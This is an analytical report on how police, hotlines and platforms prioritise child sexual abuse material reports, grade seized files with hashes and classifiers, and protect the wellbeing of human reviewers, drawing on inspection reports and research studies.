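The Child Pornography Offender Risk Tool (CPORT) is a seven-item scale for estimating whether a man convicted of an image offence will commit another sexual offence. Researchers usually judge such scales by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen man who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen man who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

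*Validation Study of the CPORT Using a Scottish Sample* found an AUC of 0.81 for any reoffending, 0.78 for sexual reoffending and 0.74 for new image offences. *Sexual Recidivism Norms by CPORT Score* (2026) pooled six samples totalling 956 men in Canada and Europe to establish how often men with each score reoffend. Babchishin (2024) found that only two tools for these offenders had been validated in more than two studies, CPORT and the older Risk Matrix 2000.

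However, CPORT is of limited use for sorting a queue of new reports. It estimates the risk that a convicted offender will reoffend, while an officer with a new report needs to know whether the suspect is abusing a child now. Evidence that CPORT predicts reoffending does not show that it can find undiscovered abuse, and KIRAT's developers do not claim that their tool predicts reoffending. CPORT is better suited to officers who supervise offenders after conviction.

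### Software for grouping and ranking reports

KIRAT requires a named suspect, because an officer cannot use an email address alone to check someone's convictions or access to children. American task forces have to choose which reports to pursue before they have a name, and they rely more on software that works with the report itself.

NCMEC's Case Management Tool lets officers receive reports, filter them by platform and many other fields, and see which ones share an identifier. All the ICAC task forces, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations now have access to it. In early 2024, however, only a few task forces worked mainly in the tool. Most preferred the older ICAC Data System, which officers already knew how to use and which also checks reports against cases from other investigations. The Case Management Tool sorts by rules that officers choose and does not predict who is an abuser,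 so it has no hit rate to test. A fair evaluation would compare how quickly units with and without it reach urgent cases.

The European Union funded the AviaTor project from 2019 to 2024 to build a database that removes duplicate NCMEC reports and ranks the rest, using hash matching, image analysis and information from open websites. Its partners included the Dutch and Belgian police, two technology companies and a German AI research centre. Police agencies in 19 countries were using the database by the project's final phase, according to Stella Polaris' *AviaTor Project*.

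Removing duplicates has an obvious benefit. Jaap van Oss, a Dutch police official, said his force might receive reports on the same material hundreds of times from hundreds of people. There is much less evidence that AviaTor's ranking helps. INHOPE's *The Tool to get the job done* says AviaTor "guarantees prioritisation", but INHOPE was a partner in the project. *The AviaTor Annual Report 2022 is out*, by Web-IQ, one of the companies that built AviaTor, mentions a comparison of data from three agencies that used it daily. There seems to be no published figure for how many of the reports AviaTor ranked highest, or how many it ranked low, led to a child in danger.

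NCMEC commissioned software to check whether the internet address in a report also appears on file-sharing networks where people exchange CSAM. A match makes a single uploaded image look much less like an isolated act. Developers finished the software in autumn 2020, but NCMEC had still not connected it to its systems when Grossman and colleagues did their interviews three years later. NCMEC was short of engineers and cautious about letting outside tools handle such sensitive data. The check would take almost no human time per report, and it could distinguish the two identical-looking reports on the detective's desk.

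### Choosing a tool when a unit can open one report in twenty

Suppose a police unit receives 10,000 reports and can open 500 of them. In 100 of the 10,000, the suspect is currently abusing a child. If officers picked reports at random, they would find five of these cases on average. A tool that rated every report as low risk would be right 99% of the time but would identify none of these cases, so accuracy is the wrong measure.

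The AUC is a better measure, but it can still mislead. The table compares two hypothetical ranking tools, with the abuse cases spread evenly within each band.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse cases ranked in the top 500 | 15 | 40 |
| Abuse cases ranked 501 to 3,000 | 75 | 20 |
| Abuse cases ranked below 3,000 | 10 | 40 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Tool A is better overall because it places few abuse cases near the bottom, but tool B is better for a unit that can open only 500 reports. That unit finds 40 abuse cases with tool B and only 15 with tool A, which ranks many more between 501 and 3,000. If the unit could open 3,000 reports, it would find 90 with tool A and 60 with tool B. The right choice therefore depends on capacity, and a unit that doubles its staff should check whether its tool is still the best one. Buyers should ask for recall at the number of reports they can open.

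The same reasoning changes how KIRAT's 97.6% should be read. Of the 1,000 suspects, 125 have abused a child. If a force could investigate only 50 suspects and drew them at random from the 450 men in the top two levels, it would find 13 or 14 abusers, about 11% of the 125. Even with a perfect ranking, it could find at most 50. Choosing suspects from the very high level would presumably work better than a random draw, but the 97.6% combines two levels and does not show how much better.

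Ranking is still worth a good deal of staff time. Suppose it takes half an hour to identify and assess each suspect, and 100 hours to investigate one fully. Assessing all 1,000 would take 500 hours, as much time as five investigations. The force could then carry out 45 investigations instead of 50 and find about 12 abusers, compared with six if it had chosen 50 suspects at random.

A unit can learn what its ranking misses only by opening some low-ranked reports. With tool B, the 9,500 reports below the cut-off include 60 abuse cases, or about one in 160. If the unit gave 50 of its 500 places to reports picked at random from below the cut-off, it would find one of these cases about every third time it worked through 10,000 reports, but lose about four cases each time from the places it gave up. Few police chiefs could defend that exchange. Pooling the effort doesn't improve it, because 61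 task forces that each opened five such reports would together find about two cases and lose about 24. Running a new tool on old cases that police have already solved would take less review time, although those are mostly cases that earlier officers thought worth opening.

### What happens to the reports at the bottom

American officers usually take the informational grade to mean that they don't need to look at a report. Many units must process every other report, even when an officer can see at once that it will lead nowhere. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah describe a detective who spends 15 minutes closing three reports about one well-known meme. If a tenth of the 31,000 reports that an average task force receives in a year were like that, closing them at five minutes each would take about 260 hours, or more than six working weeks.

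Fear of liability helps keep such rules in place. On Moderated Content's *Stanford Internet Observatory's CyberTipline Report*, Alex Stamos, one of the Stanford researchers, recalled a lawsuit against a police department that had failed to properly prioritize a report. His colleague Shelby Grossman said that some local departments had left the task force network, partly because they feared being sued if they did not investigate quickly enough. The reports they stopped receiving were probably among the more serious ones in their area, since the task force had already sorted them.

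Low-ranked reports also lose evidence while they wait. A former officer told the Stanford researchers that he might have 15 solid cases to pursue when a new report arrived. By the time he got to it, the platform had often deleted the account data. Platforms must now keep the data for a year, which should prevent much of this, but it does not help when a report waits longer than that.

The best evidence of what happens further down the queue comes from Britain, where inspectors examine the case files. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, inspected forces between February and August 2022 and published *An inspection of how well the police and National Crime Agency tackle...* (2023). In 2021 the National Crime Agency (NCA) received 104,388 cases and sent 20,038 to forces, after its analysts had set aside those that were not criminal or offered no line of inquiry, and kept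 some complex ones.

HMICFRS found that forces usually acted within 24 hours on very high-risk suspects. They often narrowly missed the seven-day deadline for high-risk cases, and often missed the deadlines for medium- and low-risk cases by a lot. Most forces did not monitor their timeliness well enough, and some did not monitor it at all.

In one case, the NCA told a force in September 2020 that someone had uploaded two videos of the abuse of a nine-year-old girl. Officers soon established that the suspect was a 17-year-old boy who lived with a sister of 12 and brothers of 10 and 15. They did nothing more until July 2021, when a supervisor reviewed the case and the force wrongly graded him as low risk. When inspectors arrived in March 2022, almost 18 months after the first warning, the force still had not acted. It had also wrongly given a low grade to more than 30 suspects who had a sexual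 interest in children and were living with children. The person grading the cases made many mistakes, and the supervisor had no training in KIRAT.

These failures to use the tool properly would not show up in a validation study, where researchers apply it with care. HMICFRS also criticised KIRAT because nobody had tested it on suspects who were women or children, and because it took no account of a child's particular vulnerability, such as a disability. One force's specialists put NCMEC reports ahead of cases from their own intelligence work, partly because a national board collected figures on the NCMEC reports. The intelligence cases often involved more risk.

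HMICFRS recommended a new tool that would cover every kind of online child abuse suspect. Police chiefs and the NCA introduced one in November 2023. It sets response times for each level of known risk and how often forces should review a case that has missed its deadline.

HMICFRS's follow-up inspection, *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse*, published in April 2026, found that delays had continued. One force had 81 cases waiting for action. Some were more than a year old, the force did not know the age of others, and nobody had checked whether the suspects had become more dangerous. Another force had sent low-risk cases to local teams without specialist skills, and one of those cases had been outstanding for a year. Elsewhere, inspectors checked ten cases awaiting device examinations and found that officers had not updated the intelligence on any of them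 during the wait.

The inspectorate attributes much of this to demand. The NCA sent forces 12,469 cases in 2023 and 20,704 in 2024, a rise of 66%. But the 2024 figure is only slightly above the 20,038 that the earlier report gave for 2021, so the recent surge looks at least partly like a return to a previous level. The 2021 figure covers the whole UK, so the two may not be strictly comparable. Staffing had not kept up in either case. Some investigators had as many as 54 active cases, and device examinations took up to two years in some forces, according to Police Professional's *Forces struggling to keep pace with rising online child sexual abuse*.

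Some forces kept up. Warwickshire Police used an NCA case management tool to look at each new case, including the image, within a day of its arrival, and had no backlog. Cheshire Constabulary tracked every case through eight stages, from initial research to trial, and recorded the date each stage began. When inspectors visited in 2024, the force had no overdue work.

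## Grading seized and reported files with fewer human views

The forensic examiners who copy and search seized phones, computers and drives also have to grade any illegal files by severity. Waits for their results are long outside Britain too. In Berlin they average about a year, according to dpa's *Kinderpornografie*. The Berlin police have hired outside firms, but Sebastian Büchner, a senior prosecutor there, says there are too few such firms. Each case the police move forward also delays others.

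The delay can leave a dangerous suspect free, because prosecutors usually can't get an arrest warrant until someone has analysed the files. In the case of the murdered 13-year-old girl, police had held the suspect's devices since March 2025, and twenty months later nobody had analysed them.

Massachusetts has a similar problem. Hoodline's *Boston Officials Warn Of Tidal Wave Of Online Child Abuse* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of reporting by The Boston Globe, describes bags of phones, hard drives and memory cards piling up at a State Police building in Milford. It gives no figure for the backlog, but one operation shows how fast such a backlog can grow. McLaughlin's *56 Arrested in Massachusetts Child Porn Sweep* (2025) reports that officers searched 34 homes and seized 229 devices in three days. If an examiner needed two working days per device (an invented figure), those seizures would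 create about a year's work for two people.

Urgent cases can still move quickly. According to the Massachusetts State Police (2026), its cyber crimes unit arrested a man in August within hours of an escalated NCMEC report about images that seemed to be new. The backlog therefore falls mainly on cases that did not look urgent at first, though an unexamined phone may hold evidence that would make one of them urgent.

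### Why one case can take most of a year to view

To test how well people grade these images, researchers drew on a British case that contained more than 300,000 of them (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017, *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Viewing them all for ten seconds each would take more than 833 hours, which is most of a year's work for an examiner who can view material for 1,000 hours a year.

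Often, most of the files on a seized device are lawful. The agreement rates that Kloess and colleagues published imply that their coders judged roughly one image in ten to be illegal. The illegal files can still number in the thousands. One Massachusetts man had more than 9,000, according to *Wareham Man Sentenced to Over Seven Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts.

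In Britain, software first compares the files with the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), a national store of images that police have already graded. An analyst has to view every image without a match in CAID and decide whether it shows a child and whether it is indecent. The analyst then grades each illegal image as category A (the most serious sexual acts), category B (other sexual activity) or category C (indecent images that show neither). Judges use the resulting report in sentencing, and more serious images bring longer sentences. Project VIC, which began in the United States, does a similar job across borders by giving police forces and makers of forensic software a common format for sharing hashes and grades.

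### What matching and classifiers save

Hash matching removes most of the repeated viewing at NCMEC, but it may save much less on a seized device. Suppose a device holds 300,000 images, 30,000 of them illegal, and the database already contains 24,000 of the illegal ones. Matching leaves 276,000 images to view. The table adds a hypothetical classifier that flags 95% of the remaining illegal images and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones.

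| What the examiner views | Images | Illegal images among them | Hours at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 300,000 | 30,000 | 833 |
| Images the database does not recognise | 276,000 | 6,000 | 767 |
| Unrecognised images that the classifier flags | 19,200 | 5,700 | 53 |

Matching saves only 8% of the viewing, because nine in ten of the images are legal. Forensic software can reduce the viewing further by discarding files that belong to operating systems and common programs. The classifier saves far more, even with a false-positive rate that would overwhelm a large platform's moderators. About one in 46 of the unrecognised images is illegal, compared with perhaps one in a million uploads to a platform, so about 30% of the images the classifier flags are illegal.

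The classifier also misses 300 illegal images. They would hardly affect the sentence of a man with 30,000, but one of them might be the only picture of an unidentified child. Examiners can check whether it missed any by viewing a random sample of the images it did not flag. A sample of 3,000 would take about eight hours and should turn up three or four of the missed images.

Michael Kallin, who heads a sexual offences department in the Berlin police, told dpa that AI has not ended the backlog, because a person always has to look in the end. He is right that a person should confirm what goes before a court, but in the example that requires 19,200 views instead of 300,000. A better reason to doubt that AI will clear the backlog is that viewing is only part of the work. Examiners also have to copy devices, read messages and write reports, and the Berlin police check the outside firms' results.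 If viewing took 40% of an examiner's time on a case, cutting it by 93% would save 37% of the total.

### How far human graders agree

A classifier learns from human judgements, and researchers usually score it against them. A high score is hard to interpret if the people making those judgements disagree with each other.

In the 2017 study, five coders judged which images from the same closed case were illegal. One was an experienced researcher. The other four worked for a British police force but did not grade such images in their current jobs. Each pair of coders had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common and agreed on 87% to 95% of them, but most of the images were lawful and many were probably easy to judge.

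Agreement between the coders looks weaker when measured by kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and the pairs of coders scored between 0.39 and 0.73. Only four of the ten pairs reached 0.61, the minimum the researchers considered acceptable. All five coders had viewed 112 images that at least one of them thought illegal, and they agreed unanimously on 39.

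Anyone who buys a classifier needs to allow for this. Take the images that at least one coder in a pair thought illegal. The two coders agreed on between 30% and 60% of these. If *J* is that share, and one coder's answers count as correct, the other coder's F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) is

F1 = 2*J* / (1 + *J*)

which gives between 0.46 and 0.75. A classifier that scored 0.7 against one coder's labels could therefore be about as good as a second person. One that scored 0.95 would probably have learned that coder's habits as well as the law. A supplier can get a fairer test by using labels that several people have agreed on, or images of children whom police have identified and whose ages they know.

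Experienced analysts did much better in Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021), *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, a pilot study of five people who graded images every day at a British police force and had done so for eight years on average. Their kappa for sorting 99 images into the three categories was 0.91, meaning any two of them chose the same category about 94% of the time.

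However, the head of their unit had picked the images, and all five analysts judged every one of them illegal. The test therefore did not show whether analysts agree on which images are illegal, the question that had divided the earlier coders. Of the 36 disputed images those coders discussed, 22 were in category C, the least serious, where an analyst may have to decide whether a photograph of a naked child is indecent at all. Grading seems to be fairly easy once everyone accepts that an image is illegal, so human judgments are a reasonable standard for a tool that proposes a category. They are a much less reliable standard for a tool that decides which images are illegal.

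Analysts in the 2021 study also disagreed about age. Individual analysts' average estimates for the same set of images ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 years. For a typical image, the highest and lowest guesses were four to five years apart, and for one badly angled image they were 14 years apart. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if all the estimates were identical, was 0.63. It rose to 0.73 when the researchers ignored any analyst's consistent tendency to guess high or low, so training might reduce some of the disagreement.

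In Britain, a four-year gap in estimated age matters little for a small child, because the law covers everyone under 18. In Germany, it could change which offence applies, because one offence covers children under 14 and another covers older minors. It could also put the wrong age range on an NCMEC label.

All five analysts found age harder to judge in boys and in children who were not white. One thought this was because most of the images they saw showed white girls. A classifier trained on the same cases would have fewer examples of these children and less reliable labels for them. Unless a supplier publishes results for each group, a buyer can't know whether the tool misses children in some groups more often than in others.

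Older teenagers are the other difficult group. One analyst found it hard to identify anyone aged about 15 or over as a child, and had to consider whether a jury would be sure. Medical training may not help. Kloess and colleagues cite a study in which doctors did no better than lay people at judging whether physically mature women in photographs were adults.

### When the machine proposes the grade

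Some tools go beyond ranking files and propose a grade for an analyst to confirm. This is quicker than grading from scratch, but analysts may stop checking carefully.

Suppose a tool proposes the wrong category for 6% of illegal files. If analysts correct four in five of these errors, 1.2% of the files end up with the wrong grade. If they correct only one in five, 4.8% do. Managers who measure quality by agreement between analysts might not notice the difference, because analysts who defer to the same tool will also agree with each other. Kappa could rise while the grades got worse.

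A manager can test for this by hiding the tool's proposal on one file in 20 until the analyst has chosen a grade. This adds little time because the analyst has to view the file anyway. The manager can also mix in files that have settled grades but deliberately wrong proposals, and count how many of those proposals the analysts correct.

Wrongly marking an illegal file as lawful is usually worse than putting it in the wrong category. A miscategorised file still appears in the court report, where the defence can challenge the grade, but a file the tool marks as lawful drops out of the investigation if nobody checks it. It is safer to let the tool propose categories and have a person check the files it would discard.

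### Errors that spread through a shared list

One grading decision can affect many cases when the hash goes onto a shared list. NCMEC was sharing its list with 78 companies at the end of 2025. If a lawful photograph got onto it, any of those companies could report every user who uploaded a copy. Automatic reporting would make the error hard to spot, since nobody at the company would look at the picture. Some courts also let police rely on a person having once viewed an identical file, which gives the original decision legal weight. A wrong grade in CAID could similarly be repeated across cases.

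NCMEC reviews a file at least three times before sharing its hash. How well this prevents lawful files from being listed depends on whether reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts one lawful file in 200, and all three must agree before NCMEC lists a file. If their mistakes are independent, one lawful file in eight million gets through. Now suppose 1% of lawful files are so ambiguous that each reviewer accepts them half the time, and no reviewer accepts any of the others. Each reviewer still accepts one lawful file in 200, but one in 800 passes all three reviews.

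The second assumption is closer to what Kloess and colleagues found, since their coders disagreed mostly about particular kinds of image. If a girl might be 17 or 19, three reviews of the same image cannot settle her age, but police who have identified her can. Reviewers should also decide without seeing one another's verdicts, or the second and third reviews will mostly repeat the first.

Triple review takes too much analyst time to use on every file. Viewing all 14.6 million files that NCMEC labelled in 2025 a second and third time would take about 81,000 hours at ten seconds per view, or about 1,000 hours each for 81 analysts, and videos would take longer. This workload may partly explain why the shared list is only about a sixth as long as NCMEC's tally of labelled files, though many of those files are presumably not CSAM.

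Extra checks would be most useful on the entries that produce the most matches. A wrong entry that matches 10,000 uploads does far more damage than one that matches two, and a fourth review of the 10,000 entries with the most matches would take under 30 hours for images. Companies could also send back any match that their own moderators reject. In late 2021, LinkedIn's reviewers confirmed fewer than half of its reported accounts, and sending back the rejected matches would have shown whether the list was at fault.

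### The BKA's automated notices

The German federal police (BKA) sent out removal notices with no human check. In May 2025 the BKA told FlokiNET, a hosting company, that one of its servers was distributing child abuse material, and urged it to remove two items as fast as possible. Both were lawful YouTube videos, one of the film composer Hans Zimmer at work and the other of a song by a Spanish opera singer. The server had only relayed YouTube's content, and it had been offline for about six months.

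FlokiNET replied within two hours. It received no answer until the news site netzpolitik.org questioned the BKA, which then withdrew the notice, as Meister (2026) reports in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*. Before the withdrawal, according to FlokiNET's *A takedown notice, a dead server, and a Hans Zimmer bass solo*, the company received an automatic reminder accusing it of still distributing the material.

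The BKA's press office said that when investigators seize large amounts of data from criminal platforms, software collects the links posted there and asks the hosts to remove whatever they lead to. No classifier was involved, and people on such platforms also link to ordinary videos. The BKA said that lawful links might have slipped through in individual cases, but it can't know how many if it doesn't check them.

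The BKA has reason to send notices quickly, since abuse images stay online until somebody asks the host to remove them. Meister also criticises it for leaving other material online that it knew about. But false notices slow down hosts. FlokiNET points out that small companies have few people to check urgent claims, and wants legal penalties for those who send false or unverified notices. Penalties might make police more careful, or just more reluctant to send notices.

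Software could have done some of the checking for the BKA. A simple test would have shown that the server was offline, and comparing the videos with known hashes would at least have shown that nobody had confirmed them as CSAM. A person could then have checked the remaining links. NCMEC staff review reported images before the organization notifies a company, and it still sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025, about 690 per working day.

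## Protecting the people who review the material

Looking at abuse images makes some reviewers ill. This also reduces how much an organisation can review, because employers limit daily viewing to prevent harm, and people who are struggling take sick leave, move to other work or resign. Researchers usually measure the harm as secondary traumatic stress, which means trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. These symptoms include intrusion (such as flashbacks and nightmares), avoidance of anything that recalls the material, and hyperarousal (being constantly on guard).

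### How many reviewers suffer

*Secondary Traumatic Stress Among Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Personnel* (Bourke and Craun, 2014) was the first large survey of American task force staff. More than 600 people answered an online questionnaire. Most had mild symptoms or none, but about 15% scored in the severe range. *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* (Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of 10.4% for a British sample.

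Some officers both examine devices and investigate cases, so they see the images and also meet the child or the suspect. To find out whether this makes the work harder, Seigfried-Spellar (2017), in *Assessing the Psychological Well-being and Coping Mechanisms of Law Enforcement Investigators*, surveyed 129 people recruited through the ICAC task forces' mailing list. They completed a 17-item checklist of trauma symptoms, where a score of 30 or more out of 85 is a positive screen for post-traumatic stress disorder. Of the 38 people who did both jobs, 42% reached that score, compared with 30% of the 20 who were only examiners and 22% of the 71 who were only investigators.

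The comparison is weak evidence. Differences this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten even if all three groups were equally stressed. The paper's table of average stress scores also puts the people with both jobs lowest, which contradicts its text. That table has the same figures as the paper's table of coping habits, so someone probably pasted in the wrong numbers. The idea is still plausible, and it matters most to small forces, which often cannot separate the jobs.

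Across the three groups, 29% screened positive, almost twice the 15% who had severe scores in Bourke and Craun's study. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because people can screen positive without having a severe score. In *Crimes Against Caring*, Brady (2017) found that nearly one in four of 433 task force staff had low satisfaction from their work along with high stress and burnout.

Platform moderators report similar levels of distress. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed moderators at an international company and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress and a quarter had low wellbeing. These results largely replicated two earlier surveys. However, commercial moderators see many kinds of content, so the results do not isolate the effect of CSAM.

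*Wellbeing Among Police Personnel Investigating Online Child Sexual Abuse* (Lundmark, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest summary of the police research, covering 33 studies. Most staff in these studies were not suffering badly, but roughly 20 to 30% had high or severe symptoms. Several of the studies draw on the same participants, so the evidence is thinner than their number suggests. Support staff may be at risk too. Cullen (2026) reviewed 62 studies and found that analysts and others behind the scenes had distress comparable to that of front-line staff.

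Many people cope well with this work. In one Australian study, 30 of 32 investigators said it had not substantially harmed their wellbeing and that they would recommend it to others. Another Australian study found that such investigators had about the same wellbeing as other police and better wellbeing than adults in general. The comparison with other police matters because police work is already stressful. A meta-analysis cited in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023) put the PTSD rate among police of all kinds at 14%.

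### What the surveys cannot show

Most of these studies surveyed people once about their own symptoms, so they miss anyone who had already left. Suppose 100 people start the work, 30 develop severe symptoms, and half of those 30 resign. A survey of the remaining 85 would find severe symptoms in 15, or 18%, even though the work had harmed 30% of those who started. Relying on volunteers can also bias the result in either direction, since people in distress may be more willing to answer a survey about stress, or may avoid it.

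A single survey also cannot separate cause from effect. If people who feel they have no control over their work report more symptoms, the lack of control may have made them ill, or the illness may have made them see the job more negatively. A symptom checklist is not a diagnosis, and it does not show what someone's health was like before they took the job.

*Longitudinal Examination of Secondary Traumatic Stress among Law Enforcement* (Craun, Bourke and colleagues, 2014) is one of the few studies to follow people over time. It questioned investigators at a federal agency over three years and found that their stress scores stayed fairly stable. This suggests that people do not steadily get worse, but also that those who start with severe symptoms may not recover while they stay in the job.

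Studies conflict on whether reviewing the material gets easier with time. Many police interviewees say their reactions fade, and one investigator interviewed by Denk-Florea and colleagues reported now being happy to eat sandwiches while viewing it. Some of the same interviewees worried about what this numbness was doing to them. In *Awe versus Aww*, an experiment with over 300 experienced content moderators, those who had done the job longest had the strongest negative experience. The police may differ because they investigate cases and sometimes see an offender convicted, whereas moderators may never see the outcome of their reviews.

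### What makes the work harmful

Mitchell and colleagues surveyed 500 Americans who viewed CSAM for work, most of them in ICAC task forces, and found almost no link between psychological symptoms and how long they had done the work, how often they viewed the material or how many still images they saw. People who often saw violence beyond the sexual assault itself had slightly more trauma symptoms, and those who viewed many videos had slightly more depression and anxiety. Lundmark and colleagues, however, found other studies in which the amount and frequency of viewing mattered a great deal.

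The surveys suggest that limiting hours will not be enough by itself. They don't show that long hours are safe, because people who find the images unbearable may arrange to see fewer of them, which would hide a real effect of exposure.

The share of abuse images in each hour of review also matters, and a more precise classifier can raise it. A reviewer who looks at 720 flagged images a day sees 72 abuse images if the classifier's precision is 10%, and 518 if it is 72%. A time limit that suits the first workload may be too long for the second. Outsourcing can also raise the share. A technician at the English force that Denk-Florea and colleagues studied described the occasional murder or fraud as a "palate cleanser". The force could send fraud and other cases to contractors, but not CSAM, which left its own staff with fewer breaks from abuse images.

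Denk-Florea and colleagues interviewed 22 people in that force, mostly forensic technicians. Ten talked about material that related to their own lives, and several found the work harder after having children. One had a flashback while a friend changed a baby's nappy. Staff sometimes swapped cases when a child was the same age as one of their own, which is easy for a unit to arrange if it has someone to swap with.

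Ten of the 22 also said that video distressed them more than still images because they had to watch the abuse unfold, and that sound made it worse. Lundmark and colleagues found the same in other studies. But in the survey by Mitchell and colleagues, people who often viewed material with sound had no more symptoms than those who seldom did. Both results could be right, because people can find a recording very distressing at the time without developing lasting symptoms.

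Working conditions were more clearly linked to health. In the same survey, people with more control over the work assigned to them had fewer symptoms and greater wellbeing, as did people who more often learned how their cases ended. More than a quarter had no control over their assignments, and about a third heard the outcome only sometimes or never. The correlations were only about 0.13 to 0.20, so each factor accounts for at most 4% of the variation between people. But managers can act on these factors with little effort. If the police tell the hotline or platform that a report led them to a child, passing that on to the reviewer takes a few minutes.

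Poor management can also harm reviewers. One technician in the English study told managers that he or she could not cope with the images. They asked for proof from a doctor and later moved the technician to another unit. The technician felt like a failure, became anxious and depressed, and needed medication. Other interviewees valued managers who noticed when someone had handled two bad cases in a month and gave the next one to a colleague. Some said that seeing an offender convicted justified having looked at the images, while never hearing the result left them wondering what they had contributed.

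### Altering what reviewers see

Greyscale and blurring are cheap and easy to add to review software. The table summarises the main trials. None used CSAM, which researchers cannot lawfully show to volunteers.

| Trial | Tool | Effect on feelings | Accuracy and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karunakaran and Ramakrishan: 76 Google moderators | Greyscale, with colour available | More positive mood; negative mood unchanged | Moderators still caught the most extreme images |
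| Karunakaran and Ramakrishan: 37 Google moderators | Blur, with the original available | Less positive mood; negative mood unchanged | Moderators found it frustrating |
| Das and colleagues: online workers | Fixed blur | Fewer expected the job to exhaust them | Accuracy fell by 12 points with medium blur and 27 with strong blur |
| Das and colleagues: online workers | Strong blur that clears under the mouse | 18% expected the job to drain them, against 40% with no blur | No loss of either |
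| Lewitzka and Takarangi: 309 online workers | Blur or greyscale, assigned at random | No benefit | Accuracy about the same |
| Lewitzka and Takarangi: 365 online workers | Blur or greyscale, by choice | No benefit | Accuracy about the same |

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports the only one of these trials run on a working review queue. Moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. The trial had no comparison group, so anything else that changed between the two periods, including the novelty of the tool, could have affected their mood.

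Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested several kinds of blur on pornographic, violent and harmless images. They recommended the version in which the reviewer moves the mouse over a blurred picture to clear a small area at a time. Participants were as accurate with a version that required a click for each area, but it seemed more tiring, and 51% of the people who used it expected the job to drain them. Each participant judged only nine images, three of them harmless, then answered questions about how they would feel doing this as a job. Their answers may be a poor guide to how moderators feel after months of the work.

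The newest experiments, by Lewitzka, Takarangi and colleagues (2026), are the most discouraging. The researchers showed people 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, and found that neither blurring nor greyscale improved people's mood or reduced their anxiety or unwanted memories of the pictures. In the second experiment, people who chose an altered version were more distressed by their unwanted memories than those who chose the originals, perhaps because more sensitive people made that choice. Many who saw blurred images said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details.

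Accuracy barely differed between the groups, each of which averaged at least 13.4 of 14 clear violations spotted. But the researchers had set the level of blur so that people could still tell what the images showed, and in the first experiment they excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14. Both choices make it harder to detect a loss of accuracy.

Lewitzka and Takarangi used random assignment and larger groups, so their results are more convincing than those of the 2019 trial, though a single session cannot show what happens over months. Employers have reason to offer these tools, since reviewers who like them lose little by using them, but should not use them to justify longer hours. Reviewers will need the original material for some tasks, because blurring a face makes it harder to judge a child's age, and colour may help identify a room or a school uniform.

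Police staff often mute videos to protect themselves, and *AURA* (2024) lists muting among the techniques that researchers have explored, along with slowing videos down, blocking faces and playing Tetris straight after viewing. No trial seems to have isolated the effect of muting on people who review CSAM. Muting by default should add little time when the picture alone shows whether a file is illegal. Investigators trying to find a child may have to listen, because a voice, a name or a language can help show where a recording was made. A unit could have one person listen and write down what matters, so that others don't have to listen.

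Efforts to improve breaks have had mixed results. In *Awe versus Aww*, moderators read 200 invented text posts and saw pictures of baby animals or landscapes during their breaks, but the pictures did little to help. *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* reports that placing positive clips between the videos, or turning the videos into cartoons, reduced negative feelings, though a cartoon filter would be little use to reviewers who have to estimate a child's age.

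### Hotlines, police units and outsourced moderators

The IWF, the British hotline, assesses prospective analysts' psychological suitability. It schedules breaks, lets analysts step away when they need to, and requires monthly counselling. These practices fit the research reasonably well, but Lundmark and colleagues found no police study that had tested any such measure as an intervention. Mitchell and colleagues did find better mental health among staff who took breaks from the material or whose agency had a wellness programme, though healthier agencies may be more likely to offer one.

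Compulsory counselling reaches people who would not ask for it. In Seigfried-Spellar's survey, only 9% of respondents had sought counselling because of the work and 16% had to attend it, while 52% thought it should be mandatory and 41% said they would go if it were optional. *Practices and Policies Around Wellness*, a survey of American task force commanders and investigators, found that stigma was the main barrier to seeking help. When everyone has to attend counselling, attendance does not show that a person asked for help.

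Support can also become harder to get even if no one abolishes it. A detective in the English study still saw a psychotherapist every six months but could no longer book extra sessions when struggling. Requests went into an occupational health queue that took months. Many interviewees had never been trained in how to view the images, and one detective said the unit was drafting in officers who had never wanted the work. A right to stop reviewing does little to protect people if they are asked for medical proof when they use it.

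Outsourced moderators have usually worked under more pressure. Contractors measure how many items each moderator handles and how often the moderator makes the right decision, and moderators told The Washington Post in 2019 that the accuracy target was as stressful as a quota. About 450 moderators in Austin, Texas, shared five counsellors. If each counsellor could hold 25 sessions a week (an assumed figure), each moderator could have had a session about once a month, and weekly sessions would have required 18 counsellors.

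In 2018 Selena Scola, a former contractor who had moderated for Facebook, sued the company, saying the work had given her PTSD. Facebook agreed in May 2020 to pay $52 million to settle the class action, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators in four US states, an average of about $4,600 each before legal fees. Each was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also agreed to provide weekly sessions with a counsellor and to mute videos and show images in black and white by default. The evidence for greyscale then came almost entirely from the Google trial, and Lewitzka and Takarangi have since cast doubt on it.

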